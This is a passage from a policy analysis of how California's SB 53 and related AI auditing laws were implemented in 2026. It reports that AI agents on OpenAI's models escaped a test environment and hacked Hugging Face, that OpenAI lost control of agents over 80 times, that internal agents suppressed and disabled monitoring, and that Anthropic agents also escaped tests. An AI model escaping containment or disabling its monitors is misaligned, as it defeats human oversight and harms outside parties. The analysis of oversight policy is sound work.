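The Senate's analysts repeated these figures in September, after the reporting duties had moved from the Department of Justice to OES. Legislators therefore voted on a bill whose cost estimate still assigned the cost of the reporting system to the Department of Justice. Some of the $2 million a year would presumably have moved to OES with the work, but the analyses do not show how much. They also leave out the cost of staffing OES with people who can judge a developer's account of a deceptive model. SB 53 provided no money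 and did not let the state charge developers fees.

### The case for dividing the work, and against it

Using existing offices avoided the slowest parts of creating a regulator. California did not have to find nine board members who knew about AI and had no financial interest in the industry, or wait for the Senate to confirm them. Each office also received work somewhat like what it already did, though CDT's experience was mostly with the state's own computing. The Working Group had suggested using existing regulators where possible.

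Separating the office that learns from incidents from the office that punishes companies may also lead developers to describe mistakes more frankly, since their reports would not go straight to the official who could sue them. SB 53 separates the two less firmly than the aviation system the Working Group described, because OES may pass an incident report to other state agencies and the law does not bar them from using it against the company.

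The main objection is that no office has all the relevant information. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to stop using a model internally if it reaches a certain level of hacking ability. A summary sent to OES shows that the model has reached that level, and an employee tells the Attorney General that the company is still using it. Together, these facts suggest that the company has broken its framework, for which it could face a penalty. But OES has no duty to compare the summary with the framework, and the Attorney General may never see the summary.

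The law expressly lets the offices share incident reports and whistleblower reports with each other. It does not mention sharing the internal-use summaries, and it tells OES to keep those to people with a specific need to know. The Attorney General might qualify, but a careful official could reasonably hesitate to share them. The law's list of people to whom employees may safely disclose a danger includes the Attorney General and federal authorities but not OES, although California's general whistleblower law might protect some reports to OES.

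Another reply is that the public can do much of the checking, since anyone may read the frameworks and release reports. Journalists and researchers can notice when a company weakens a commitment or leaves out a test. But they cannot check whether conduct inside the company matches those commitments, because the evidence is in documents that the public records law does not cover.

The July version of SB 53 created no regulator, but it would have given the Attorney General the incident reports, whistleblower reports and audit summaries, along with the power to sue. One existing office could then have compared the evidence. Eight staff might not have been enough, and companies might have been more guarded with an office that could sue them, but the proposal still weakens the claim that California had to choose between a new agency and divided responsibility.

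Under the enacted law, the Legislature comes closest to that position. It receives the annual reports from OES, the Attorney General and CDT, and it alone can change the definitions. However, it will usually see only anonymized totals. The three agencies also will not be able to draw on one another's first reports, because CDT's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, the same date that OES and the Attorney General become required to report.

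## 2026: how the existing bodies have carried out SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but the first annual reports from OES, the Attorney General and CDT are not due until 1 January 2027. Evidence about the law's first year therefore comes mainly from budget papers, the offices' own announcements and a lawsuit against OpenAI. These sources are incomplete, so the offices may have done work that does not appear in them.

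### The reporting portal at OES

OES has opened the reporting channel that the law requires. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a secure portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Large developers can also use the portal to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The page quotes the statute's rule on those summaries but does not explain how a company should judge a borderline incident, though the form inside the portal may.

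It is unclear how many people at OES read the reports, or how many reports have arrived. For 2026–27, Newsom requested two positions and $717,000 for OES to carry out AB 979, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026). AB 979 is a separate law that requires the Cybersecurity Integration Center to write a playbook on sharing information about AI and cybersecurity. The new staff might have ended up helping with SB 53 reports too, since the same center hosts the portal.

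### One manager at the Department of Technology

For CDT's work on SB 53, Newsom requested one permanent manager and $360,000 in one-time money for temporary staff or consultants. The manager would be CDT's main contact with GovOps, OES and the Attorney General, but would not gain any new right to see confidential filings.

Besides reviewing the law's definitions each year, CDT's small team planned to assess the technical and social risks that frontier models pose to Californians, follow federal and international standards, and consult academics, companies, civil society groups and other public bodies. CDT warned that it would miss its reporting deadline without the requested money. The request gave that deadline as June 2027, but officials told Senate staff that this was a typing error and that CDT would deliver its first report by 1 January.

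On 23 April, Senate staff recommended approving the request, but that does not establish that the final budget included the money. Newsom and legislative leaders announced that budget on 26 June, according to the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). It is also unclear how far CDT had got with its recommendations by December.

Even with full funding, the department had little time, because the budget year began on 1 July, six months before the report was due. In the same April agenda, a different CDT team expected to advertise its new jobs by August and finish hiring in January 2027. On that timetable, the SB 53 manager could have started just as the first report was due, leaving consultants and existing staff to write most of it.

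### CalCompute

GovOps's requests at the April hearing were for a teaching grant program, a civil rights office for schools and an education council. It did not ask for money for the CalCompute cluster, though legislators could still have funded the cluster elsewhere in the budget.

In November, experts advising Newsom were still proposing ways to pay for CalCompute. They suggested a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had also supported funding CalCompute during his campaign. This suggests that the cluster still had no secure funding, though the Legislature might have paid for the planning stage alone. It is unclear whether the planning consortium ever met.

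### Whether developers had to report the July attack

The first serious test of SB 53's reporting rules came in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the activity at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to such tests.

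Accounts of the attack describe stolen credentials and intrusions into computers, but no injuries. That rules out most of the law's categories.

| Incident that developers must report | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was reported hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Almost certainly not, because there was no sign of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage |
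| Loss of control causing death or injury | No, because nobody was reported hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The break-in exposed five datasets, far less harm than *California SB 53* (2025) requires for a catastrophic risk. The attack did resemble one of the routes to catastrophic risk that the law lists, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

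The deception category offers the best argument that OpenAI had to report the attack, because it does not require any injury. However, an agent that escapes through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone. The category also excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI could not easily have relied on that exclusion, because it was testing the models' hacking ability, not their honesty. It would also have had difficulty denying that the attack showed a greater risk, since the company itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents could get around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

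SB 53 therefore did not clearly require a report, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge each of these points. If the attack qualified and OpenAI knew enough by 21 July, when it announced the incident, its report was due by 5 August.

A later disclosure fits the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this by deception during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

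Summaries of SB 53 could have misled readers about which incidents companies had to report. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) listed cyberattacks without mentioning the conditions for reporting them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) left out deception, the one category that might have applied in July.

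OES might also have learned of the danger from the confidential summaries of internal use, since the July tests involved a model that OpenAI had not released. On the standard three-month schedule, OpenAI would have sent about two summaries before the attack. But the summaries cover only the risk assessments a developer has carried out, so they would not have included the weakness in OpenAI's test environment if OpenAI had not assessed it.

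### What outsiders cannot know

Public accounts of the summer's incidents do not establish whether OpenAI reported any of them to OES. The same is true of Anthropic, whose agents also escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. The companies can announce that they filed reports, but the public records law does not require OES to release them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company reported late, left out important facts or decided that it had nothing to report, or whether OES passed a report to the Attorney General.

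The first annual report from OES may not reveal much more. OES must anonymize the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to CounselStack's copy of the law.

If OES reports no incidents for 2026, that could mean nothing serious happened, the summer's attacks fell outside the definition, or companies failed to report incidents they should have.

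### The Attorney General's case against OpenAI

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month, he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. He said in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that his office was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry was complying with California law.

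Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, four months after the attack. He alleged that the company had knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it tested them. He wrote in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK, citing the complaint, reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. More than 50 had therefore remained private, although losing control of an agent does not always lead to a successful attack.

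The complaint attributes the figure of 80 to OpenAI's admission, not to SB 53's reporting system. OES might also have forwarded some reports, but Bonta evidently still lacked a full account. He alleged that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The court has not ruled on the allegations.

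Bonta brought the case under two older and broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's title page does not list SB 53, but the case could still include an argument based on it, because the state can use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge a breach of another statute.

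Under the older laws, Bonta does not have to show that the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. He can also ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. But the fines are much smaller. Bonta asked for $2,500 per defendant per violation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It might count violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a separate one.

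The lawsuit supports the Joint California Policy Working Group's view that existing regulators can deal with some AI harms under their current powers. It also shows how much a regulator still depends on the company for information. SB 53 was supposed to reduce that dependence, but its definition of a "critical safety incident" left out most losses of control that hurt nobody.

### The proposed AI unit in the Department of Justice

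A case like this requires lawyers who understand how AI companies build and test models. In 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney proposed a permanent program to build this expertise in SB 69. The bill would have required the Department of Justice to designate an AI team, recruit or train legal and technical specialists, and work with universities, civil rights groups and other state agencies. The department would also have reported to the Legislature every year from 2027.

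The department expected to need 28 positions and outside consultants, at a cost of $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). It said it could not do the work without extra money. The annual cost per position was the same as in its estimate for SB 53, but the AI unit would have had three and a half times as many staff because it would have handled all kinds of AI cases, including criminal ones.

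Two policy committees approved SB 69 unanimously before the Appropriations hearing on 20 August 2025, but it is unclear whether the bill became law. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that Bonta, in a 2026 interview with Reuters, described building up his office's expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation program. The program sounds much like McNerney's proposal, but an Attorney General can organize existing staff into a team without a new law, so SB 69 may not have passed and Bonta may not have received money for 28 positions.

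The OpenAI complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, as many people as the department had expected to need for all its SB 53 work. These lawyers presumably have other cases too, but a single lawsuit can occupy a large part of a team that size.

### Proposals to widen the reporting rules

Newsom responded to the incidents on 18 September by ordering GovOps and OES to recommend changes to state law. He wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order suggests he did not think SB 53 covered such incidents adequately.

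Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November, after four outside experts had advised on them. They included wider incident reporting and would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, shorter than the 72 hours in the bill he vetoed in 2024. They would also extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The Legislature, which was not due to return until 7 December, would have to pass new laws to make these changes.

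A wider definition would also mean more work for OES. If it had covered every loss of control that OpenAI disclosed to Bonta, OpenAI alone would have sent OES more than 80 reports. A 48-hour reporting deadline does little good if reports go unread for a month, so OES would need staff who could quickly identify the urgent ones.

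## 2026: a proposed AI safety commission and the auditing laws that were signed

While state offices were putting SB 53 into practice, legislators considered another state body for AI. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to set standards for the private firms that audit AI systems. Amendments removed the commission a week before the 2026 session ended. On 9 September Newsom signed the amended bill, which gives the commission's work to GovOps. The same day he signed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state.

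### Private regulators, then a commission

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March, McNerney replaced its contents with a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. The Attorney General would choose these bodies for renewable three-year terms, after reading each applicant's plan for handling risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping control. Each body would have to withdraw certification from any product that did not meet its requirements.

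The March text would have given a company a defence against liability if its certified model injured someone or damaged property. In May, amendments reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill later that month.

McNerney revived the bill on 5 January 2026 without the presumption. Private bodies would still certify products, but they would now be called "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and a new commission in GovOps would choose them. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the commission would also compare testing methods, advise the governor and Legislature, and keep formal contacts with state agencies that buy or use AI.

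Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, sponsored the bill. It argued that IVOs could adapt to new technology faster than conventional regulators, and compared them to the private bodies that set accounting and green-building standards. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The technology trade group TechNet complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives and sufficient guardrails".

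The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 on 27 January. The cost section of the floor analysis still described the 2025 version, in which the Attorney General chose the private bodies, so it included no estimate of the commission's cost.

### Seven members in a new agency

In June, McNerney moved the proposed commission to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which opened on 1 July 2026. Newsom had created the agency by splitting an older one that also handled housing, and had appointed Rohit Chopra, a former director of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to lead it. The new agency mainly regulates businesses and protects consumers, which made it a more natural place for the commission than GovOps.

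The June text also changed the commission's job. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the commission would write two kinds of standard for auditors: a "minimum compliance standard" to test whether an AI system met California law, and an "advanced safety standard" to test whether it went substantially further. For example, state law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A minimum standard might have tested whether an operator's protocol worked as the law required, and an advanced one whether the chatbot also recognized indirect signs of distress.

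IVOs would specialize in the advanced standards. The commission would set the qualifications for auditors to become IVOs and decide when the state could suspend or remove an auditor. The commission could not fine a developer or block a model, and the bill created no liability merely for failing to meet one of its standards.

The membership changed at the committee's hearing on 1 July.

| Member | June text | July text |
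|---|---|---|
| Business with more than 100 workers that develops or uses AI | Governor appoints | Governor appoints |
| Business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or uses AI | Governor appoints | Governor appoints |
| Academic with experience in AI safety research | Governor appoints | Governor appoints |
| Civil society representative | Governor appoints | Speaker of the Assembly appoints |
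| Workers' representative | Governor appoints | Senate Rules Committee appoints |
| Accounting profession | President of the California Board of Accountancy, or a designee | Governor appoints an accountant with experience of auditing technology |
| Attorney General, or a designee | Automatic seat | Automatic seat |

#### Encode's objection

Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, offered to support SB 813 if the Legislature could appoint "a meaningful share" of the members. It wanted to prevent any one branch of government from having undue influence over the standards. McNerney agreed to give the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each.

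This only partly met Encode's request. The governor's share fell from five of the seven seats to four, or 57 percent, nearly the same as on the nine-member Board of 2024. Unlike SB 1047, the July text did not require the Senate to confirm the governor's choices. It also did not bar commissioners from having a financial interest in the AI industry, although general state ethics law might have limited how they voted.

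#### The Chamber of Commerce's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 unless McNerney amended it. It argued that no seven people could know enough to judge technical standards for health care, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Established standards organizations bring together thousands of specialists and often take years to agree on a standard.

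The committee's staff suggested that McNerney could give the commission more staff, perhaps by integrating it more closely with its parent agency, or have working groups draft each standard and recommend it to the commission. The bill already required working groups, but only to gather the views of interested parties.

Commissioners can rely on expert staff and adopt standards that others have written, so the Chamber's argument was not decisive against a seven-member body. Under the bill, the commission would have started by evaluating existing standards. But the bill specified no staff, so the commission's ability to do even this would have depended on how much help the agency provided.

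The Chamber also complained that the bill did not explain how the commission would adopt its standards or what legal force they would have. The standards might be advisory, or they might become requirements in practice if courts or other laws relied on them. The Chamber feared that if the commission did not have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, it could issue "quasi-regulatory standards" that companies could not properly challenge.

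This objection was the stronger one because, under the bill's definition, a minimum compliance standard would help determine whether a system met state law. A company that failed the standard could reasonably expect trouble even if it was officially voluntary. The committee's staff suggested tying the final adoption of standards to the Administrative Procedure Act, but this was not among the amendments McNerney had agreed to, and the July text did not mention the act.

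TechNet added that companies operating nationwide could face conflicting definitions of good practice, because Ohio and Connecticut were considering similar schemes. It also warned that SB 813 might conflict with two other California bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, which it said would set audit rules for frontier models. The committee described both as companion chatbot bills, so the overlap was probably smaller than TechNet suggested.

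### How the commission disappeared

On 13 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted 11 to 3 to approve SB 813, McNerney's bill proposing the commission. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) lists only one amendment, "to remove contingency language", and a referral to the Rules Committee. The amendment removed a clause that would have cancelled SB 813 unless AB 1405 also became law, so SB 813 could now take effect on its own.

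The commission was still in the version printed that day. McNerney's own amendments of 24 August deleted it, along with its two kinds of standard, and made GovOps responsible for designating IVOs. The chaptered text (the version filed as law) in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no commission, although the website's summary still describes one.

None of these documents explains the change. Cost was probably not the only reason, because the committee responsible for costs had just let the commission through. Convenience was one likely motive, since AB 1405 put its registry of auditors in GovOps and the same agency could now handle both registration and IVO status. The amendment also removed the seven members the Chamber had criticized and the standards whose legal force it had questioned, so McNerney may have been responding to the opposition, but there is no direct evidence of this.

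A smaller amendment on 26 August changed what auditors would examine. Two days earlier, the bill defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements of state law. The final version defines it as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with the law. An auditor might now confirm that a company has a working procedure for testing its chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot is safe enough.

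The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed the same day with no votes against. Seven senators had opposed the January version.

#### The e-Safety Advisory Commission

Newsom also signed AB 1709 in September. This online safety law, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, did create a new commission, the e-Safety Advisory Commission. From June until 24 August, SB 813 had said that if AB 1709 created its commission, the section establishing McNerney's commission would have no effect, and the e-Safety Advisory Commission would do the work on AI auditing instead. The Assembly privacy committee wanted to avoid two overlapping commissions.

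California would therefore not have gained a separate AI commission even if the 13 August version of SB 813 had become law. The e-Safety Advisory Commission would have written the standards for AI auditors. That work is much more technical than the commission's name suggests, and it would have carried more influence over companies than an advisory role usually does. Lowenthal's bill would have determined who served, and SB 813's list of seats would have lapsed, including the two legislative appointments Encode had won and the places for an accountant and an AI safety researcher.

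The signed version of SB 813 gives the e-Safety Advisory Commission no role. GovOps must consult "relevant" state agencies where appropriate and could ask for the commission's advice, but it does not need the commission's approval.

### What an independent verification organization does

Under the signed law, an IVO is an AI auditor that GovOps has designated as an expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. Companies, nonprofits, academic institutions and individuals may apply. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe their proposed tests and methods. The law gives GovOps until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements, the criteria for choosing IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them.

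GovOps must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and can stay independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. An IVO can lose its designation for misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity, among other reasons.

GovOps must look at standards that professional bodies, companies and other governments have already published, and match its own procedures to existing auditing rules where practicable. It does not have to write AI safety standards itself, which answers much of the Chamber's worry about expertise, since judging an auditor's competence takes less knowledge than writing safety tests for every industry. GovOps must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, and report their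 findings to the Legislature.

The law is unclear about who can apply. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", which the law defines as someone who assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A research group that tests whether models can help build weapons might never do that kind of audit. Under another clause, an IVO does not have to audit legal compliance to register, so legislators apparently wanted such groups to be eligible. GovOps may have to settle the point in its criteria.

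#### Little information for the state

SB 813 requires each IVO to send GovOps and the Legislature an annual report covering only its methods, its funding and governance, and any changes to the information in its application. The bill does not give GovOps the results of audits. The first report is due no sooner than a year after the IVO's designation.

Suppose an IVO hired by an AI developer finds that the developer has repeatedly ignored its published safety framework. The Attorney General could seek a penalty for this under SB 53, but SB 813 does not require the IVO to report the finding to GovOps or the Attorney General, or to publish it. The developer could correct the problem, or keep the report to itself and hire a different auditor the next year.

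SB 813 will give the state more information about the people who check AI companies than about the results of those checks. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the Attorney General would have received a summary of every audit.

#### Why a company might hire one

SB 813 states that companies do not need an IVO or an audit to develop, release or operate an AI system in California. Amendments to the bill also reduced the legal protection it offered companies in return for being assessed.

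| Version | Who designates the private assessors | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certification is a defence to liability |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Certification creates a presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Commission in GovOps | None stated |
| July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using the commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
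| Signed law | GovOps | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the meaning of the phrase is unclear. A "relevant" audit could also help the person suing, since any warning in it would be good evidence that the company knew of the danger. Some companies might therefore prefer narrow audits or none, while others could still want an audit to reassure customers, insurers or investors.

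Some proposals elsewhere went further. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large frontier developers hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models and said the government should be able to block those that failed, which went well beyond what his company had asked of California in 2024.

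Sen. Jerry McNerney said SB 813 put into law one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group. His office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". But SB 813 does not include the legal safe harbour for outside researchers that the group also wanted, or a right of access to a company's models.

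### The registry of auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers a larger group than the IVOs. From 1 January 2029, anyone in California must register with GovOps before offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit. As in SB 813, a covered audit is one that examines the internal controls that state law makes necessary. Hiring an auditor remains voluntary for AI companies.

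To register, an auditor must give GovOps its contact details, the California laws it audits against, any professional certifications and a description of its procedures. Registration is mostly a disclosure requirement, since GovOps must judge an auditor's expertise only if the auditor also applies to be an IVO.

The law also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or taking a job in which a financial or personal interest would probably affect their judgement. A person who was responsible for a subject at an AI company must wait 12 months before auditing that subject there. Each report must explain the audit's scope, results and limitations, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and how it could fix any problems. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. GovOps can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to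 the Attorney General.

In 2025, the California Board of Accountancy warned that an earlier version of the law could produce inconsistent audits and leave two regulators overseeing the same people. The final law partly addresses these concerns. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the rules on independence and reporting, and the Board of Accountancy coordinates enforcement against them.

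The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had called the 2025 bill a premature "mandatory third-party AI auditing regime", according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). This was misleading, because that version required no audits itself and applied only to those required by other state laws. The coalition was right that AI auditing had few agreed standards or qualified people, but that was also a reason to register auditors and set basic rules before making audits compulsory, which is roughly what the two laws do.

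#### What the registry might cost

GovOps estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The money would pay for an online registration and complaints system, its maintenance, and staff to run the program and coordinate enforcement. The range was wide because GovOps did not know how complex the system would need to be.

The lower figure was two and a half times the Department of Justice's 2025 estimate of $2 million a year for SB 53, so a task can be expensive even when an existing agency does it. The AB 1405 estimate may not fit the signed version, which changed the auditors' duties and gave GovOps a later deadline to start.

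The 2025 text would have let GovOps charge auditors enough to cover its reasonable costs. These fees could have been a heavy burden in a new profession. If 50 auditors had enrolled and the program had cost $5 million a year, each would have paid $100,000 annually. Small research groups might have stayed out, leaving the work to large accounting and consulting firms.

### Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which also led to the proposals for wider incident reporting. The order directed GovOps to finish the requirements for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. It also moved up the opening of the auditor registry, but the Mondaq article gives the new date as 1 May 2027 in one place and 1 December 2027 in another.

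A governor can tell GovOps to work faster but cannot change a statute by executive order. Auditors who register early will do so voluntarily, because the legal duty still begins in 2029. AI companies are still not required to use auditors.

The May deadline gave GovOps less than eight months. The criteria for IVOs probably count as regulations, in which case GovOps also has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, because SB 813 contains no exemption. The 45-day comment period would fit, but GovOps would have little time to convene the working groups, draft the criteria and revise them after objections.

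The order also asked GovOps to work with national experts on four possible changes:

- placing IVOs on site at frontier AI companies;
- having IVOs check companies' safety frameworks, release reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government could verify;
- making companies report incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The first two would give IVOs much more to do than the signed law does. An assessor working inside a company could notice a danger before release, while one who visits once a year depends on the company's records. But a permanent assessor might become too close to the company's staff, or rely on the company for most of its income. GovOps would need stricter rules on payment and rotation than SB 813 contains, and the Legislature would probably have to pass a law before the state could place assessors in companies that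 refused them.

When Newsom published the resulting recommendations in November, he promoted the kill switch as a way to halt dangerous releases. The proposal goes further than the shutdown duty in SB 1047 because the government would also check that the switch worked, for which it would need technical staff or a trusted IVO. Even a reliable switch could not stop stolen copies of a model from running elsewhere.

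The experts' idea of funding CalCompute with a surcharge on auditors' fees also fits poorly with current law, because a company could avoid the surcharge by not hiring an auditor. The state could count on the money only if it made audits compulsory.

Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January 2027, before both of the order's 2027 deadlines. He could keep the faster timetable or withdraw the order and return to the statutory dates. He supported CalCompute during his campaign, but that does not commit him to on-site assessors, a kill switch or compulsory audits.

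## State bodies that were created, and what may explain the difference

California legislators removed proposed AI bodies from two bills, the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 and the standards commission from SB 813. But California's voters created a new technology regulator in 2020, Utah opened an AI office in 2024, and New York is now staffing an office to oversee the same kind of developers that SB 53 covers. Illinois, like California, gave the work to existing bodies, but it kept mandatory audits.

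### The California Privacy Protection Agency

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's consumer privacy law. Voters created it in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24, a ballot measure promoted by Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer. The measure needed no committee vote or governor's signature. It also appropriated $5 million for the agency's first year and $10 million a year after that, adjusted for the cost of living. The Legislature can add to this funding, but it may amend the measure only in ways that further its purpose.

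The agency is outside the cabinet-level agencies. The governor appoints the chair and one other member of its five-member board, and the Attorney General, the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one each. SB 1047 seems to borrow from the agency's rules. Both limit board members to eight consecutive years, forbid them to take instructions, and let whoever appointed them dismiss them at any time.

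The privacy agency's powers go well beyond those SB 1047 proposed. It writes regulations, audits businesses, subpoenas records and, after a hearing, imposes fines. Proposition 24 set the fines at up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional or involved children's data.

The first members took their seats in 2021, and the agency completed its first regulations in March 2023, almost nine months after the measure's deadline. The California Chamber of Commerce then won a court order delaying enforcement, which an appeals court overturned in February 2024. By 2025 the agency had a few dozen staff and was fining large companies, including Honda ($632,500) and the retailer Tractor Supply ($1.35 million).

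The agency also finished regulations on automated decision-making that year. Newsom had urged it in an April 2025 letter to narrow the draft, and the final version covered fewer systems. The letter may not have been decisive, because the board had its own reasons to narrow the rules, including the cost to businesses. Still, the governor appoints two of the board's five members and can pressure the agency publicly.

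### Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy

Utah created its office through an ordinary bill, SB 149, which Governor Spencer Cox signed in March 2024, six months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The office is part of the state's Department of Commerce and depends on its budget. The first director, Zachary Boyd, a mathematician from Brigham Young University, began with a small team.

The office's main tool is an agreement that relaxes the rules for a company. A company that wants to try an AI product in a regulated field can apply to the office's "learning laboratory". If the office accepts, the two sides can agree on safeguards and on reduced penalties or time to correct a violation. The agreement can last up to 12 months and be extended once. The office studies the results and advises legislators.

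An early agreement covered ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot. The office's work on these chatbots contributed to a 2025 law that restricts how they may use and sell personal information. Another agreement allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew some prescriptions.

The office does not supervise frontier developers or collect reports of dangerous incidents. Companies come to it for what it can offer them, which helps explain why the industry had little reason to fight it. Legislators also limited their commitment by setting the law to expire in May 2025, a date they later extended to July 2027. Utah's example shows that a state can set up an AI office quickly and cheaply, but it is weak evidence about whether a state could have set up the Division.

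### New York's DIGIT office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a much closer comparison. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies many of SB 53's definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, she complained of broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

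The agreement made the companies' duties more like California's while giving the state a stronger body to oversee them. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an audit requirement, with reports going to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, New York's counterpart to OES. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires no audits but creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office answers to the department's superintendent.

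The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It has several powers that no California body holds under SB 53:

- It can make regulations to carry out the act and consider requiring further reports or publications from developers.
- It registers large frontier developers, which must disclose their main owners and renew the filing at least every two years.
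- It can fine a developer $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for failing to register or correct false information.
- It can pass both incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

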